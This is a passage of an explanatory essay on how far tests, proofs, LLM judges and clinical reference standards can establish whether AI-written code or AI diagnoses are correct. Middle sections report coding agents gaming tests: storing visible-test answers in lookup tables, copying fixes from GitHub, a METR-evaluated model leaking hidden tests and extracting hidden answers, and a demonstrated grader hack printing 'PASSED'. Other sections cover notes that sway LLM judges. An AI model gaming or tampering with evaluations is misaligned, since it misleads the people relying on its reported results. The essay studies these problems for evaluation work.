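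They then looked for errors that the developers' tests would miss. Their tool, PatchDiff, shows a language model the agent's patch and the original fix and asks it for a test that one passes and the other fails. It found such a test for 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference isn't necessarily an error, so the researchers inspected a sample of 77 by hand. They judged 28.6% of the sample certainly wrong and estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were incorrect.

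One of those wrong patches came from an attempt to repair SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. In one of its modes, SymPy failed to create a point with ordinary coordinates because it wrongly treated them as imaginary. The agent's patch turned off the check for imaginary numbers in that mode. The error disappeared and the tests passed, but SymPy would now accept points whose coordinates really were imaginary. PatchDiff generated a test that tried to create such a point. The original fix correctly rejected it, but the agent's version accepted it.

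In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) give the highest estimate for SWE-bench Verified. They had GPT-5 write tests for lines of code that the original tests didn't exercise, then write deliberately faulty patches that still passed and new tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 19.8% of the passing patches from the top 30 agents (2,184 of 11,041) and lowered the leading agent's score from 78.8% to 62.2%.

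New tests can also be too strict. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found that, in 53, the tests they had added required details of the original fix. They corrected those tests before counting rejected patches. Leaving out the 53 tasks lowers the count to 1,683, or 15.2%.

Even Yu and colleagues' leading example of a wrong patch is debatable. The task is to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The original fix converts the password to text first, but 25 agent patches don't, so they fail a new test that uses a numeric password. A careful developer might well add the conversion, but the issue, as Yu and colleagues quote it, never mentions passwords that aren't text. One could argue that this test is too strict by Aggarwal and Hu's standard.

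The disagreement stems from the oracle problem. To judge whether a test is too weak or too strict, someone has to decide what the task required, and the issue description often leaves that unclear. For the agents in these studies, it seems fair to estimate that between a tenth and a fifth of passing patches on SWE-bench Verified were wrong. That estimate shouldn't be applied to newer agents or to projects with better tests.

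### When an agent aims at the tests

Tests become weaker evidence when an agent can use their results to choose what to submit. Suppose an agent can't solve a task, and each wrong patch it writes has a 20% chance of passing the tests. If it tries ten wrong patches and the tests' misses are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. An agent's attempts usually resemble one another, so the real figure will be lower, but it can still be far above 20%.

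In the earlier calculation, if 60% of patches are right and the tests start to miss 80% of the wrong ones, a passing patch is right only 64% of the time, which is hardly better than the 60% expected without testing.

Training can have the same effect on a larger scale, because developers reward coding models when their patches pass hidden tests. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) explains that a wrong patch that passes earns a reward, which can stall or derail learning. If a test is too strict and accepts only some of the reasonable solutions, training favours patches that happen to match details the task never specified.

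*SpecBench* (2026) compares how often agents' code passes tests they can see with how often it passes hidden ones. The visible tests check individual features, and the hidden ones check whether the features work together. The gap between the two pass rates grows as the tasks become more complex. Some agents built features that worked separately but couldn't share data. Others stored the answers to the visible tests in a lookup table instead of building the feature.

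An agent may also tamper with the grading system. Dan and colleagues found that the original SWE-Bench Pro ran its tests in the same workspace the agent had just used. To demonstrate the danger, they wrote a script that left the project's code alone and replaced Python with a program that printed "PASSED". The script received full marks. They now apply each patch to a fresh copy of the project and test it there, so changes elsewhere in the workspace don't carry over.

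Copying is harder to notice because the copied patch can be correct. Dan and colleagues report that one frontier model copied the original solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. Passing the tests was therefore poor evidence that the model could have written the code unaided, though it was reasonable evidence that the code worked.

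A model may also have seen the solution in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI, its developer, considered almost impossible to pass from their descriptions. In one task, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added that parameter around version 4.1. An agent can therefore pass an overly strict test by remembering the answer.

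In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems independently, showed how much a score can depend on such behaviour when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need for them. METR counts any attempt to improve a result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy as cheating. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

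METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The first figure follows METR's usual practice. It may be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. It may also be too high, because undetected cheating still counts as success. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

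Only the first treatment makes sense for someone who wants to know whether the code does what the task asked, because a stolen answer doesn't show that the model can do the work. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, although METR says this review did not change its conclusions.

### What a proof adds

Formal verification requires a program, a specification written in mathematical language, and a proof that the program meets the specification on every permitted input. A proof checker accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic. Lean and Rocq are widely used proof checkers. Dafny, a programming language, leaves much of the proof to an automatic solver.

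For the list problem, a first attempt at the specification might have two conditions. For any input lists `a` and `b`, the result `r` must satisfy:

```text
1. Each number in r is larger than the one before it.
2. Every number in r is also in a and in b.
```

The first condition requires the result to be sorted and free of duplicates. Nobody could prove that ChatGPT's function meets it, because [8,1,6] is a counterexample. But a function that always returns an empty list satisfies both conditions, so a proof checker would correctly accept a proof that it does, even though the function is useless.

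The specification needs a third condition:

```text
3. Every number that is in both a and b is also in r.
```

With all three, only one result is possible for each pair of lists. A proof then rules out the scrambled order, the missing elements and every other wrong result, including those on inputs no tester would have thought of. The proof still depends on assumptions, such as that the checker has no faults and that the mathematical model of the programming language matches how the computer runs it. It doesn't cover speed or memory use unless the specification includes them.

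Proof checking suits code that AI systems write because the result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how many attempts it took. A sound checker rejects every invalid proof, whereas an agent that submits ten wrong patches may get one past a test suite by luck. However, the agent must not be able to change the specification or add the conclusion as an unproved assumption. Proof languages allow such assumptions so that people can work with unfinished proofs, but a judge can search for them automatically.

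A failed attempt at a proof is less informative than a failed test. The program may be correct even though the agent didn't find a proof, whereas a failed test at least provides an input and a result to examine.

Proof also moves the oracle problem into the specification. If the same agent writes both the program and the specification, it may misread the request the same way both times, and the proof will still succeed. Someone still has to compare the specification with what the user wanted, which takes a minute in the list example. For a web framework like Django, developers would first have to specify mathematically what thousands of functions should do, and the typical GitHub issue contains only a few sentences and an example.

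Even a complete specification can miss the purpose of the code. Suppose a shop wants to find customers who appear on two mailing lists, and it uses a function that someone has proved returns exactly the entries the lists have in common. Ana is on one list as "Ana@example.com" and on the other as "ana@example.com". The function treats these as different entries, so the shop misses her, because nobody specified that capital letters don't matter.

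### What tests observe poorly

The shop's requirement was easy to state, and a test would have caught the problem if someone had thought to write one. In other cases, users may disagree about what they want. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) points out that software engineering is partly a social process, so one engineer's oracle may differ from another's. Some questions about a program may have no single right answer for a test to encode.

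Security is difficult to test because ordinary tests use inputs that the developer expects, while attackers look for inputs that nobody expected. For example, a function that saves uploaded files under whatever name the user provides will pass a test with "photo.jpg". But if the name begins with "../", which on many systems refers to the folder above, the function may overwrite a file outside the upload folder. An automated judge can test for known types of attack, but passing those tests only rules out the specific attacks they include.

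Maintainability concerns how easily other people will be able to understand and change the code later, so it may not affect today's results at all. The people with the most relevant experience are a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) asked four of them to review AI-written patches for three projects in SWE-bench Verified: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. ("PR" stands for pull request, and "main" is the official version of the code.)

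The maintainers reviewed 296 patches written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the oldest) to Claude 4.5 Sonnet (the newest). Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers weren't told who had written each patch, and they either accepted it or requested changes.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, all of which had already been merged into the projects. To account for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would receive an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the models' scores on the automated tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR summarizes that maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the models' patches that passed the tests,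 even allowing for the noise in maintainers' decisions.

Maintainers rejected some of these patches over style or a project's conventions, and a patch with such problems may work perfectly. They rejected others because the patch broke other code or didn't solve the problem, errors that stronger tests might have caught. The study's overall acceptance rate therefore combines the correctness of the code with its quality.

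The maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task on which the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI, by contrast, found flaws in 59.4% of the tasks it audited. The results may differ because OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that a strong model had failed, and because the maintainers' sample of 27 tasks from three projects was small.

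METR notes several limits to its results. The agents had one attempt each and couldn't respond to comments, as human developers usually can. The maintainers lacked their usual automated checks and may have recognised some of the old human patches, which would have raised the baseline. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may write code that maintainers like better. The low acceptance rate for human patches may be the most lasting result, because it means that even a project's maintainers are an unreliable reference standard for a single decision.

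After a project accepts a patch, new evidence comes from people using it. Developers may revert (undo) the change, or users may report a failure. Users supply inputs that neither the agent nor the test author chose, so this evidence is more independent than another test written from the same description. It can also reveal a slow memory leak or a conflict with another program, which a short test run would probably miss.

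Developers can base new tests on some of what a program does in use. *Production Monitoring to Improve Test Suites* (2020) presents Pankti, a tool that observes a running program and writes tests from what it records. These tests can show whether a later version behaves differently, but their expected results come from the recorded behaviour, whether or not it was correct. If Pankti had monitored ChatGPT's list function, it might have recorded [8,1,6] as the expected result, and the test would fail once somebody fixed the function.

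Reverts are ambiguous evidence too. A team may undo a correct change because it conflicts with other work or because the company has dropped the feature. A judge needs the reason for a revert before counting it against the code, and developers don't always record it. The absence of a revert is weak evidence that the code is right unless people have used the code enough to run into its faults. The list function could run for months on small numbers that happen to come out in order, and the user might not notice when it returned a scrambled list.

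## How accurate are judges that read code without running it?

A judge can't always run the code it has to grade. It may lack the right packages or data, the project may have no tests for the feature, or a developer may want to rank thousands of candidate programs without running each one. In execution-free judging, the judge only reads the code, so it has to predict what the program would do.

Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, give an example of how hard it can be to judge code without running it. The task is to change every number in a list to the same palindrome (a number that reads the same backwards, such as 1221) while changing the numbers by the smallest total amount. One program sorts the palindromes by distance from the list's median and tries only the 1,000 closest. The other tries every palindrome below a billion.

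Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the second program because it judged that the first might miss the best palindrome. The first program can't miss it. The total cost never falls as the target moves away from the median, so the best palindrome is either the nearest one below the median or the nearest one above it. The second program tries about 110,000 palindromes, which means about 11 billion subtractions for a list of 100,000 numbers, so it would probably run out of time. The first program passes the problem's tests and the second fails them, so running both would have settled the question without this mathematics.

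### Choosing between two programs

The pair comes from a benchmark that Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeJudgeBench*, built to measure execution-free judging. They started with 1,055 competition problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection that keeps adding new problems so that models are less likely to have seen them in training. They then made 5,352 pairs, each with one correct and one faulty answer, for three tasks:

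- **Code generation (2,103 pairs).** Several models wrote programs for each problem, and the researchers paired a program that passed all of LiveCodeBench's tests with one that failed.
- **Code repair (2,409 pairs).** The models received a faulty program and its error message and tried to fix it. Each pair has a repair that passed the tests and one that failed.
- **Test generation (840 pairs).** The models received a problem and a test input and wrote the output they expected. Each pair has one right and one wrong expected output, for different inputs.

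The labels for the first two tasks depend on LiveCodeBench's tests, so a faulty program that the tests miss would count as correct.

The instructions tell most of the judges to solve the problem themselves before comparing the two answers. They must then pick one, although other researchers have built multi-agent code judges that decline to guess. Guessing would score 50%. Jiang and colleagues tested 26 judges, including these (accuracy in %):

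| Judge | Thinking model? | Code generation | Code repair | Test generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 82.0 | 84.9 | 79.5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | yes | 79.2 | 83.3 | 77.3 |
| QwQ-32B | yes | 76.9 | 78.2 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 71.2 | 71.5 | 54.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | 58.3 | 65.9 | 53.2 |
| Self-Taught-70B | no | 57.4 | 59.9 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | no | 53.2 | 57.9 | 53.3 |

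A thinking model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and on this benchmark that reasoning matters more than model size. Qwen3-8B, a thinking model, beats Self-Taught-70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters and was trained specifically as a judge. Most of the thinking models are also newer, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of thinking.

Comparing generated tests is the hardest task for most judges. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because models see fewer such tasks in training and the judge has less information. It sees only the problem and the two proposed tests, so it has to work out the right outputs itself, which a correct program could compute in a fraction of a second.

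The order of the answers also affects accuracy. Each judge saw every pair twice, once with the correct answer first and once with it second, and for some judges accuracy differed by up to 14 percentage points between the two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to prefer whichever answer came second. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected. This preference isn't visible in the table because the scores average the two orders, and a developer who shows each pair only once may get a noticeably different result.

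### Judging one program at a time

Outside benchmarks, people usually want to know whether a single program works and have no second program to compare it with. Jiang and colleagues approximated this by having ten open thinking models score each program separately from 1 to 5. Most of the models gave both programs in a pair the same score about half the time. QwQ-32B scored the correct program higher in 46% of pairs, the faulty one higher in 7%, and the two equally in 47%.

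Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, asked eight models directly whether single functions were correct. They took the problems from CoderEval, a Java and Python benchmark, and discarded those whose tests an empty or dummy function could pass. The models judged 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions, some written by people and the rest by the same eight models. The researchers compared the verdicts with the test results.

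GPT-4-turbo was the best judge overall, with these results:

| | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Correct functions accepted (sensitivity) | 72% | 46% |
| Wrong functions rejected (specificity) | 50% | 65% |
| Cohen's kappa with the test results | 0.21 | 0.10 |

If half of all functions are correct, 59% of the Java functions and 57% of the Python functions that this judge accepts are correct, compared with 50% without a judge. Changing the prompt made little difference. GPT-4-turbo's kappa stayed between 0.05 and 0.21 whether the prompt asked for a rationale, asked for step-by-step reasoning, or came from earlier work on code judging.

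Judges rejected some correct code because they applied criteria that weren't in their instructions. For example, a judge might reject a correct function for being inefficient, although the judge was told to check only whether the function did what the description said.

Missing context might explain other errors. The judges saw the description, the function's signature (its name and inputs) and the code, but not the rest of the project. Some CoderEval functions depend on code elsewhere in the project, so even a careful reader can't be sure what they do. However, the competition problems in CodeJudgeBench need no surrounding project, and models that don't think at length were often close to guessing there too. More context alone would therefore probably not have made GPT-4-turbo a reliable judge. It is an old model, so its scores are weak evidence of how well current ones would do.

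### Notes that change the verdict

A judge that can't test a program may rely on what someone says about it. Zhao and colleagues measured this by adding short notes to the instructions for CodeJudgeBench's pairs of answers, without changing the code. Each answer in a pair had its own note, and the notes usually made the first answer sound better. For instance, one pair of notes called the first answer a refined revision and the second an unrefined draft.

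The table gives accuracy on code generation (in %) for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small open model for code, and for a GPT model whose version the paper doesn't specify:

| Note about the first answer | Qwen, correct answer first | Qwen, correct answer second | GPT, correct answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 44.3 | 80.0 |
| Confident, constructive tone | 92.6 | 8.4 | 88.9 |
| Refined revision | 86.9 | 16.8 | 89.2 |
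| Follows an expert handbook | 78.1 | 23.9 | 84.2 |
| Comes from a well-known model | 66.1 | 38.7 | 82.5 |
| Long and highly detailed | 30.4 | 72.1 | 70.0 |

With the note about tone, Qwen chose the first answer about 92% of the time, whether it was right or wrong. Its change from poor to excellent in the first column of results therefore doesn't mean that it became a better judge, as the second column shows. The note about length made the model choose the second answer more often.

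To save money, Zhao and colleagues tested GPT only with the correct answer first, so its higher scores may also reflect a bias towards the first answer. GPT was most sensitive on test generation, where its accuracy fell from 77.5% to 62.5% when a note said the first answer came from a well-known model, and to 61.0% when a note mentioned rich formatting and trivia.

The third judge, Qwen3-4B, shifted by at most ten points on code generation. But it returned a usable verdict on only 44% of all pairs, often because it reached its output limit before finishing, and the accuracy figures exclude the rest.

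Some of these notes would be relevant if they were true. Someone who has revised a program for correctness may well have removed a bug, so a note saying so deserves some weight. But the judge can't check the claim, and a coding agent can easily make the same claim about its own work. Hiding everything except the code isn't clearly better, though. Jiang and colleagues found that judges scored about two points higher on average when they saw the full response, with its explanations, than when they saw the code without comments.

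Asking the same judge twice doesn't solve the problem either. Without any notes, GPT gave the same verdict in both runs on 85% of code generation pairs, 93% of repair pairs and 70% of test generation pairs. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B did so on 59%, 66% and 50%. The note about tone raised Qwen's consistency on code generation to 86% because the model kept following the note, so a developer who took repeated agreement as a sign of reliability would have trusted its verdicts more when they depended less on the code.

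### Judging conduct and quality

Running a program can't reveal every problem with a coding agent's work. An agent may finish its task but install packages that nobody asked for, or edit a function without looking at the files it depends on. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests for eleven such problems. It detects seven by comparing files or analysing the code automatically. For the other four, a language model reads the log of what the agent did.

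To check these judges, three annotators independently labelled 200 agent runs, and the majority vote served as the reference standard. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of three judges, agreed with the annotators as follows:

| Problem in the agent's run | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to read the required files, or read others | 96.5% | 0.85 |
| Did not do what the task asked | 72.0% | 0.37 |
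| Changed the computing environment unnecessarily | 92.5% | −0.01 |
| Wasted computing resources | 93.5% | −0.02 |

The judge does best at checking whether the agent read the required files, where it has a list and can look for each file in the log. Deciding whether the agent followed its instructions is harder, because the judge has to track every action over a long run and work out whether the combined result meets the requirements.

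Do and colleagues attribute the low kappas in the last two rows mainly to the rarity of violations, but the judge also missed every violation of these two kinds that the annotators found in this sample. Across 200 runs, the judge and the annotators disagreed on only 15 about the environment and 13 about wasted resources. With so few disagreements, kappa can be negative only if they never flagged the same run for the same kind of violation.

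The validation included few violations, so it is only weak evidence that the judge is bad at finding them, but there is no evidence that the judge is good at it. Do and colleagues then used the same judge to measure how often agents misbehave. The validation gives little reason to trust the judge's result that one agent made unnecessary changes to the environment in 53% of its runs on tasks that involved running or testing code.

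High agreement can also be misleading for file reading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each agreed with the annotators on 85% of runs, but their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were 0.08 and −0.01. Results for one judge don't apply to another, even when both read the same log.

People may also disagree about the quality of code. Crupi and colleagues also studied code summaries, the short descriptions that tell other developers what a function does. Nine people graded 1,163 summaries from 1 to 5 for content, conciseness and ease of understanding, with three graders per summary. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can handle more than two raters and graded scores. Alpha for content was 0.81 for Java and 0.69 for Python. For the other two criteria, it was between 0.56 and 0.62.

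GPT-4-turbo agreed moderately with the human graders on code summaries, which is better than it did on correctness. This is probably because judging a summary means comparing the description with the code, which requires understanding the code but not predicting its result for every possible input.

Judges of maintainability are harder to validate. In METR's study, maintainers rejected many patches that their own projects had already merged, so a judge that disagrees with one reviewer isn't necessarily wrong. A useful validation would need several reviewers per patch.

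### Will stronger models make running code unnecessary?

These weaknesses may be temporary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 59% across CodeJudgeBench's three tasks, and Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 80%. If models keep improving, reading a program may become as reliable as running it, and developers might not have to set up a machine for every project.

Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) provide some of the best evidence for this view in *Solver to System*. They collected 32 small programs that simulate physical processes such as the spread of heat or the motion of waves. For each, they made a faulty version that still ran but got the physics wrong, for example because a sign was flipped. Each judge first gave a verdict from reading alone, and could then take up to six actions, such as changing the simulation or analysing its output, before revising the verdict.

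Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking turned off, gained 9.3 percentage points from this second stage. The newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, with thinking set to high, was already right 93% of the time from reading the code and gained only 1.9 points. Whenever it correctly rejected a program, it also identified at least one of the lines the researchers had corrupted. Gemini 2.5 Flash, even with high thinking, identified none of the real faults in 31% of its correct rejections.

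Running the code sometimes misled the weakest judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking turned off. When the researchers replaced the comments with misleading ones, it accepted only 25% of the valid programs after running them, and it reversed some of its correct rejections. So a judge needs some skill at reading code to benefit from running it.

But these are textbook-style programs for well-known equations. A strong model has probably seen the correct formula many times, which makes a flipped sign easier to notice. Results on competition problems depend much more on difficulty. These are the accuracies on CodeJudgeBench's code generation pairs (in %), with Zhao and colleagues' GPT results for comparison:

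| Judge | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9 | 90.0 | 62.2 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 98.6 | 88.5 | 56.3 |
| GPT, correct answer first | 96.9 | 88.0 | 60.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.6 | 61.8 | 43.9 |

The best judges are accurate enough on easy programs that they hardly need to run them, but on hard ones they do little better than guessing. The comparison is partly circular, because Jiang and colleagues called a pair hard if the top judges tended to get it wrong. The GPT model is a useful check because it wasn't among their 26 judges, and its accuracy also fell to 60%. Some hard pairs may also be mislabeled. If a faulty program passed the tests, a judge that spotted the fault would be marked wrong.

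A second reason for doubt is that better models write code whose faults are harder to see. Twelve judges averaged 79% accuracy on pairs of programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 65% on pairs by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is better at programming. Part of the gap arises because each model's pairs come only from problems it sometimes fails, and a stronger model fails on harder problems. But a similar selection occurs in practice, because a judge is most useful on tasks that the model writing the code might get wrong.

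The gap widens when a judge has to choose among several programs. Jiang and colleagues collected five attempts at each problem and counted a success only if the judge preferred a correct program to every faulty one. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 82% of cases when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written the programs, and in 42% when Gemini had written them itself.

CodeJudgeBench's judges date from 2025 or earlier, and current models would probably score higher, even on the hard pairs. But to make running the code unnecessary, they would have to read code as well as today's coding agents write it, including on problems where those agents fail. They would also lack facts that aren't in the code, such as which version of a package is installed on the user's machine or what a remote service will send back. A good judge can predict that a program will break if the service changes its format, but has to send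 the service a request to find out whether the format has changed.

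## What counts as the true diagnosis?

If a judge doubts a program, it can run the program again on a new input. Nobody can rerun a patient, so anyone who grades a diagnosis depends on what doctors happened to test, write down or learn later. The usual reference standards differ in what they can establish and in which patients they cover:

| Reference standard | What it can establish | Typical wait | Who gets it |
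|---|---|---|---|
| Microbiology | Which organism is in a sample | Hours to days, or weeks for tuberculosis | Patients with a suspected infection that doctors can sample |
| Genetic test | Whether the patient carries a particular variant | Days to weeks | Mostly patients with cancer or a suspected inherited disease |
| Tissue examination | What the cells in a sample look like | Days | Patients whose doctors suspect enough to justify a biopsy or surgery |
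| Imaging | Changes large enough to see | Minutes to days | Patients with symptoms and access to a scanner |
| Autopsy | Which diseases left traces in the body | Days to months after death | A small minority of people who die |
| Clinical follow-up | How the illness developed | Days to years | Patients who come back or answer the phone |
| Expert panel | What several doctors conclude from the same information | Weeks to months | Mostly research participants |
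| Discharge codes | What the hospital recorded, often for billing | Days to weeks after discharge | Nearly all inpatients, in countries that use them |
| Published case | What the treating team finally concluded | Months to years | The few patients whose illness a journal finds instructive |

### How often these standards err

Laboratory results often describe a sample precisely but leave more doubt about the patient's condition. A bacterium in a blood culture may have come from the skin around the needle. A genetic test may find a variant that nobody knows how to interpret. In *Performance of ACMG-AMP Variant-Interpretation Guidelines among Nine Laboratories* (Amendola, Jarvik and colleagues, 2016), nine laboratories classified the same variants on a five-step scale from benign to disease-causing. They initially agreed on 34% of the variants, and on 71% after discussing them.

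Doctors often treat tissue examination as definitive, particularly for cancer. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (2015), Elmore, Longton and colleagues had 115 American pathologists read breast biopsies and compared their diagnoses with the consensus of three experts. The pathologists matched the consensus 75% of the time overall and 96% of the time for invasive cancer, but only 48% of the time for atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it). Before the three experts met, they had agreed unanimously on only 75% of the cases.

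Elmore and colleagues had deliberately included many difficult biopsies. They later estimated that about 92% of diagnoses would match the consensus in the mix of cases pathologists ordinarily see. The reference diagnoses used to evaluate an AI system on breast biopsies could therefore be very good or rather poor, depending on how many of the cases are borderline.

Scans miss disease too. *Multidetector Computed Tomography for Acute Pulmonary Embolism* (Stein, Fowler and colleagues, 2006) compared CT scans for blood clots in the lungs with a combination of other tests. With poor-quality scans excluded, CT detected clots in 83% of the patients who had them and gave a correct negative result for 96% of those who didn't.

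Autopsies can correct earlier diagnoses, but they come too late to help the patient and can't show everything. An abnormal heart rhythm, for example, may leave no trace. *Changes in Rates of Autopsy-Detected Diagnostic Errors Over Time* (Shojania, Burton and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 53 series of autopsies. In the median series, doctors had missed a major diagnosis in 23.5% of cases.

Discharge codes add a clerical step, in which a coder translates the doctors' notes into standard categories. In *Systematic review of discharge coding accuracy*, Burns, Rigby and colleagues (2012) reviewed British studies that checked codes against patients' notes. The median accuracy for diagnoses was about 80%, although coding had improved after hospitals' payments came to depend on it. These studies tested only whether the codes matched the notes, so a correctly coded misdiagnosis would count as accurate.

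The final diagnosis in a published case is probably more reliable than a discharge code, because it usually rests on more tests than an ordinary diagnosis and editors have reason to prefer cases with a firm answer. But readers can't examine the patient to check it, and selecting for firm answers leaves out the many patients whose doctors never reached one.

### Illnesses that nobody can confirm

For many psychiatric disorders and conditions such as migraine, no laboratory test or scan can confirm the diagnosis. Tests can only rule out other causes, and the diagnosis depends on what the patient reports and how a clinician interprets it.

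The American Psychiatric Association measured how well clinicians agree when it tested the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual, DSM-5. Two clinicians separately interviewed the same patient, between four hours and two weeks apart. Regier, Narrow and colleagues (2013) report the results in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*. These are some of the values of kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance:

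| Diagnosis | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (which includes dementia) | 0.78 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 |

Some of the disagreement may have come from the patients, who can describe their symptoms differently on different days. But if an AI system's diagnoses of depression agree poorly with one psychiatrist's, a second psychiatrist's diagnoses might also agree poorly with the first's. The disagreement alone is therefore little evidence of whether the AI system or the first psychiatrist is wrong.

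Other illnesses have a confirming test that nobody performs because the patient gets better first. A doctor may attribute a cough to a virus or to bacteria, and a week later the cough is gone. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on clinics in Nairobi that phone patients eight days after a visit. About 96% of those who answered felt better.

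When nearly everyone recovers, recovery is weak evidence that the diagnosis was right. Suppose 97% of correctly diagnosed patients feel better after eight days, compared with 94% of misdiagnosed ones. Recovery is then only 1.03 times as likely after a correct diagnosis as after a wrong one. Failure to recover is stronger evidence, because it is twice as likely after a wrong diagnosis, but few patients fail to recover.

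### Selective testing, borrowed answers and treatment

Even an accurate test can mislead if only some patients receive it. Michigan Public (2026) describes an infant in Nairobi whose clinician heard an unusual heart sound while an AI tool was checking her work. She referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She says that without the tool she would have sent the child home. The records would then probably have shown no defect and no mistake.

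Suppose such a tool examines 10,000 infants, 100 of whom have a heart defect, and flags 60 of those 100. Every flagged infant sees a specialist, but only one in ten of the others does. The specialists find the 60 defects that the tool flagged and 4 of the 40 that it missed. In the records, the tool caught 60 of 64 defects, or 94%, but it actually caught 60 of 100, or 60%.

Selective autopsy can also make diagnosis look less accurate than it is, because doctors tend to request autopsies when a death puzzles them. Shojania and colleagues estimated that a modern American hospital that autopsied 5% of its dead would find major errors in about 24% of those cases, but in only about 8% if it autopsied everyone who died.

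One remedy is to test people whom doctors would not have tested. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, did this at two clinics in Nigeria. After the ordinary visit, research staff offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anemia to patients with relevant symptoms. Blood tests were consistent with anemia in 10.9% of the adults in the analysis, and physicians had not ordered a test for more than nine in ten of the patients with those results. A study that relied on the tests physicians ordered would have counted nearly all of these patients as free of anemia.

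The reference diagnosis can also come from the system under test. Suppose a model suggests antibiotic toxicity for the patient who drank hand sanitizer, the doctor accepts the suggestion, and the hospital records it at discharge. An evaluation that uses the discharge record will mark the model correct. This is the same mistake as letting ChatGPT save the output of a function it wrote as the expected result of that function's test, except that the doctor's signature makes the record look independent.

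Treatment can remove the evidence that would confirm a diagnosis. In *Blood Culture Results Before and After Antimicrobial Administration in Patients With Severe Manifestations of Sepsis* (2019), Cheng, Stenstrom and colleagues took blood from 325 patients before they received antibiotics and again within two hours afterwards. Cultures detected bacteria in 31% of the patients before treatment but only 19% afterwards. A judge given only the later result might reject a correct diagnosis of a bloodstream infection.

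Doctors can't ethically withhold antibiotics from such patients to see what happens. If a patient recovers, the antibiotic may have cured an infection, or the illness may have passed on its own. Prevention is even harder to judge, because a doctor who correctly recognises an approaching heart attack may prevent the event that would have confirmed the diagnosis.

### What an imperfect reference does to a score

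Errors in the reference lower the score of a good system even when they have nothing to do with the system's own errors. Take a yes/no question, such as whether a patient has pneumonia. Let s be the share of cases in which the system is right and r the share in which the reference is right. If their errors are independent, the two agree in this share of cases:

agreement = s × r + (1 − s)(1 − r)

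The first term covers the cases where both are right. The second covers those where both are wrong, which on a yes/no question means that they give the same answer. If both are right 90% of the time, they agree in 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of cases. Against the same reference, other systems would score as follows:

| True accuracy of the system | Score against a reference that is 90% accurate |
|---|---|
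| 80% | 74% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 86% |
| 100% | 90% |

The better system still gets the higher score, but the differences shrink, and nobody can tell from the score alone that the last system is perfect. The second system disagrees with the reference in 18% of cases, but in half of them the system is right and the reference is wrong.

When many diagnoses are possible, two wrong answers will rarely match, so two sources that are each 90% accurate will agree closer to 81% of the time.

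The effect is much larger for a rare disease. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have it, and the reference misclassifies 10% of the sick patients and 10% of the healthy ones. The reference then labels 180 people as sick, of whom only 90 are. A perfect system identifies all 100 sick patients, but only 90 of them are among the 180, so it appears to miss half of all cases.

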